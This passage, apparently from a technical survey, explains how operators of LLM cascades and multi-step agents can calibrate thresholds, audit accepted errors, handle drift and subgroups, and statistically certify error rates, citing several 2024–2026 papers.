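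Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example, the 1,000 calibration queries have an effective sample size of 800. If only 5% of them had been hard, it would be about 280.

In practice the operator has to estimate the weights. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) weights past cases by their similarity to current ones, then adds a margin for the remaining difference and the small effective sample. In the paper's test after a shift, the median margin was 67.5 percentage points, for a target of 8%. The measured error rate was 0.3%, but with such a large margin the bound could not have shown that the system met its target.

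Retraining causes another problem because, as *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains, a system that learns from the outcomes of its own decisions changes which data it collects next. An earlier method still guarantees risk control in expectation in that setting, but only if its weights are exact.

### A new model or a new prompt

A provider can update a model without changing its name, and the new version may assign higher confidence to the same wrong answers. The old threshold then accepts more of these wrong answers. An operator can detect this by running a fixed set of queries every day. Since the inputs never change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the model or the software around it.

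The remedy often takes little work. The reference answers in the calibration set are still valid, so the operator can run the same queries through the new model, mark its answers and set new thresholds. The operator should do the same after changing a prompt. The operator needs new labels only if the queries have changed too, or if people have to mark each answer by hand.

How much of a cascade a model change affects depends on which model changed. Replacing the last model doesn't affect errors in the answers that earlier stages accepted, but it can change the total error rate and any guarantee relative to the large model. Replacing the first model changes which queries reach every later stage. During their pilot, Guo and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-4o-mini for classification queries. They report that routing adjusted without retraining, but give no error rates from before and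 after the swap.

### Recalibrating as answers arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold after every query. If the cascade accepts a wrong answer, the threshold rises by γ(1 − α), where γ is a small step size. Otherwise it falls by γα. Adding up the steps over T queries gives

average accepted-error rate = α + (final threshold − starting threshold)/(γT).

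If scores lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.01, the average can exceed α by about 10 percentage points after 1,000 queries and by about one point after 10,000. This bound holds for any sequence of queries, however they change. But it limits only the long-run average, so a month of deferring nearly everything can offset a month of bad answers. Deferred queries also count as error-free, so the selective error rate (the error rate among queries that are not deferred) can stay high.

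Kotte tested this kind of adjustment with a selective error target. When the test data came from later in the same datasets, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations and adaptive ones in 1 of 25. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, both missed it in 14 of 16 cases. These were very hard cases, with a 10% target and models that got 40% to 84% of the new queries wrong. The published formula also has the wrong sign. The system answers when the score is above the threshold, so an error should raise the threshold, but the formula lowers it. If the code has the same mistake, those 14 failures are poor evidence against the standard method.

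Kotte also proves a limit that doesn't depend on the formula. Suppose a system learns whether an answer was right only when it releases that answer, and the queries can change in any way. No procedure that ever answers can then guarantee its selective error rate at all times. The system gets no feedback while it withholds answers, so the error rate may have risen to any level by the time it starts answering again. A monitor that also received labels for withheld answers never missed the target on the same 16 transfers.

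Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use such full feedback to get a guarantee that holds at every moment. Their example is a hospital where an automatic checker tests every answer for dosage errors and the like. For each of 15 thresholds, the system keeps an imaginary bankroll that starts at 1. Every right answer that the threshold would accept increases the bankroll slightly, and every wrong one cuts it. If the threshold were unsafe, the bankroll would have a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The system can therefore check it after every query without extra risk, and use the loosest threshold that has passed. (The real bar is higher than 1/δ because 15 thresholds share δ.)

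Across 16 kinds of shift, this method was the only one of ten that stayed within its error limit and kept answering in every test. The theorem allows the error rate to exceed α by an amount that shrinks as the system releases more answers, and it assumes that safe thresholds become unsafe only slowly between scheduled restarts. Certification can also be slow. With the published bet-sizing rule, at α = 5% and δ = 10%, the first threshold passes only after about 2,000 accepted answers without an error. The guarantee covers only mistakes that the checker can detect.

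### Errors that nobody sees

Most cascades have no automatic checker. In the 1,000-query example, people label the 100 deferred queries by answering them, but the 900 accepted answers get no label unless a user complains. The new labels are little help in estimating the error rate on accepted answers, because the small model would get about 30% of the deferred queries wrong, compared with 3% of the accepted ones.

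Some methods learn from partial feedback. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) learns a model's accuracy from delayed human answers, but evaluates the result by its cost relative to the best policy and sets no limit on errors. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) aims to limit the selective error rate, but it uses feedback on the answers given, which an ordinary cascade lacks.

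The operator can keep checking the guarantee with audits, in which a reviewer answers randomly drawn queries without seeing the model's answers. Deferred queries in the sample need no review, because they cannot be accepted errors.

To detect a rise in the accepted-error rate from 4% to 6%, the operator needs a sample of about 750 queries. At 90% coverage, roughly 675 of them need review. If the operator raises the alarm at 40 or more accepted errors, it will go off about 4% of the time when the true rate is 4%, and about 80% of the time when it is 6%. A service that handles 5,000 queries a day and audits 1% of them needs 15 days to collect the sample. Over those 15 days, the higher error rate would produce 1,500 extra wrong answers. Auditing 15% of queries would give a result after one day.

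Renewing the certificate takes more data than detecting a rise in the error rate. If the true error rate is 4%, the operator needs about 2,000 sampled queries for an 80% chance of passing the binomial test at α = 5% and δ = 10%.

An operator can also audit doubtful answers more often. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) selects each case for labelling with a known probability and divides any error found by that probability. If the operator reviews 20% of low-scoring accepted answers and 5% of high-scoring ones, an error in the low-scoring group counts as 5 and one in the high-scoring group counts as 20. The estimated error rate is right on average as long as no probability is zero. Very small probabilities slow the audit, because a single error counts for so much that the bets have to be small. With a minimum audit probability of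 5%, the largest safe bet is about a twentieth of what it would be if people reviewed everything.

Xu and colleagues also use the bankroll method, so the operator can check the results at any time. By contrast, an operator who repeats the ordinary 750-query test every week on fresh samples has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the error rate stays at 4%. The bankroll method assumes a fixed source of queries, so it cannot keep certifying a cascade once its queries drift.

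### Averages that hide a group

Suppose 5% of queries are in Portuguese, and the cascade accepts a wrong answer for 23% of those and 3% of all others. The overall rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 23% = 4.0%, which meets a 5% target. The cascade could even accept a wrong answer for every Portuguese query and still meet the target, if it made no mistakes on the others.

The same thing can happen within a single action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) considers an agent that pays invoices by filling in several fields. The average error over all fields can be within the allowed limit even when the recipient or the account number is wrong too often. The remedy is to calibrate each type of field separately, which also works for languages, topics or customers.

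Each group then needs its own data. The minimum of 45 error-free accepted answers at α = 5% and δ = 10% applies to every group, and dividing δ among 20 groups raises it to 104 per group. If a language accounts for 1% of queries, a random sample would need at least 10,400 queries to provide 104 in that language. Sampling the rare group deliberately and certifying it separately takes much less work.

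When a group has too few examples, calibration can prevent the system from working for that group. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines a triage system that sets a separate threshold for cases in which the event of interest occurred. At α = 10%, a finite threshold requires at least nine such cases, but a calibration set of 31 was expected to contain only 7.1. With 40 calibration cases, the expected number was above nine, yet 39.6% of random splits had too few. This shortage led to a high rate of human review, and a better score would not have helped.

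Operators should define the groups before looking at the errors. Someone who searches hundreds of possible groups will find a few that look terrible by chance, and may also find some that look safe by chance.

### Choices made after looking

Comparing several cascades on the certification data carries the same risk as testing many thresholds without a correction. If ten model pairs all have true error rates just above α, and the operator tests each at δ = 10% on a separate sample, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65%. The same risk arises when the operator uses the certification data to choose the score, the prompt or the order of the models.

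In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on 19 families of tasks. Each router had to keep its selective error rate below a limit of 30%, 50% or 70% and its coverage above 40% or 60%. They built the routers on 20% of the data, audited them on another 20% and tested the chosen router on the rest.

| How they chose the router | Deployed a router | Deployed router broke a limit |
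|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that met both limits in the audit | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Chosen on separate data, then audited once | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Required a 5-point margin in the audit | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Required a 10-point margin in the audit | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| MARC-P | 85.8% | 0.7% |
| Learn then Test with a Holm correction | 78.4% | 0.1% |

Choosing the router on separate data removed the bias from picking one that looked good by chance, yet a fifth of deployments still failed. The cheapest router's measured rates tend to be close to their limits, and a measured rate just inside a limit is weak evidence that the true rate is inside it. The failures were often substantial. When the cheapest router failed, it missed a limit by 3.2 percentage points on average. More failures involved coverage than errors.

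MARC-P, the researchers' own method, computes an uncertainty bound for each router and also requires a 5-point margin on both limits. Among the routers that pass and cost at most 25% more than the cheapest of them, it picks the one that clears the limits by the most. It has no finite-sample guarantee for the router it selects. Learn then Test with the Holm correction, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, does have a guarantee but deploys a router less often. A plain 10-point margin did nearly as well as either method, but nobody could have known in advance that 10 points would be enough.

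Trying successive values of α until one passes is another form of the same mistake. For a single frozen cascade, the operator can validly report the binomial upper bound instead. If that bound is 6.3%, the operator can promise an error rate of at most 6.3% with the original failure probability, even if the cascade has already failed the test at 5%. This promise doesn't hold if the operator also changed the threshold along the way, unless the bounds are valid for all the thresholds simultaneously.

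It is safest to build, choose and certify a cascade on separate data, as Sun and colleagues do. A cascade that fails and is then repaired needs to be certified again on fresh data. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies a finite-sample guarantee to the choice of prompt, which most teams still write by hand or tune for the best average score.

### Handoffs within an agent's task

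When an agent completes a task in several steps, such as searching a calendar, choosing a meeting and moving it, a cascade can decide at each step whether the small model should act or a larger one should take over. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes one such system, StepGate. The small model proposes an action, and a classifier estimates the chance that the action will fail. The classifier uses the model's token probabilities, the format of the tool call, agreement between repeated proposals, earlier errors and the possible harm.

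Younesi tested it on 100 scripted tasks with a mean of about four steps, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps completed correctly | Steps sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 48% | 70.5% | 0% |
| One choice of model per task | 57% | 77.1% | 30% |
| Random handoff | 60% | 78.2% | 30% |
| StepGate | 69% | 84.0% | 30% |
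| Large model only | 82% | 91.0% | 100% |

The gain over choosing a model once per task is probably real, with a 95% interval of 2 to 22 points. The gain over random handoff could be due to chance, since its interval of −0.6 to 18.8 points includes zero.

StepGate's classifier is calibrated, but Younesi claims no guarantee. Steps in one task are not exchangeable, because each depends on earlier handoffs and on what the tools returned. The results show this dependence. If steps failed independently, an agent that gets 84% of them right would complete a four-step task 50% of the time, but StepGate completed 69%. Failures may cluster in the same tasks, and some agents recover from mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibrated confidence in each step does not produce calibrated confidence in the whole task, particularly when an agent can retry a failed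 call.

Feedback is also scarcer than for single queries. *ORACLE* (2026) notes that one task may involve hundreds of model calls, and the outcome is known only at the end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore trains the confidence at each step to predict the final outcome. This cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, but again gives no guarantee. The trained agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

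Younesi suggests treating whole tasks as the exchangeable unit. Opoku and Banahene prove a guarantee of this kind. They give each step a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1 and combine the scores for the whole run:

run score = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 give a run score of 0.35. Conformal risk control then sets the highest run score that the system will accept. The steps can depend on one another in any way, since the proof compares only complete runs. The guarantee bounds the expected accepted-error rate, which is the share of all runs that the system accepts even though a step has failed.

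In one test, a scripted agent looked up passages and answered questions from them, with a target accepted-failure rate of 8%. After the researchers made the search harder, calibrating on the final answer alone gave a rate of 12.2%. Scoring the whole run gave 1.0%, with slightly fewer interventions. Weighting for drift did not change the failure rate in this test, so the improvement came from including the search step in the score.

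This guarantee applies to accepting or rejecting a finished run. By then, the agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run early, but their theorem limits only false alarms. The theorem also uses the actual error at each step, which is rarely known while the agent is working. Actions that cannot be undone therefore need a separate check before the agent carries them out.

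The proof also does not apply directly to StepGate's kind of handoff. Changing StepGate's threshold changes which model acts, and so changes every later step. An operator cannot tell from a recorded run what would have happened at another threshold, and a stricter threshold can turn a success into a failure. The operator can still certify such an agent by freezing it together with its handoff rule, running it on fresh tasks and applying the binomial test to whole-task failures. StepGate failed 31 of its 100 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of future ones, the test at δ = 10% would let the operator promise a failure rate of at most about 38%.
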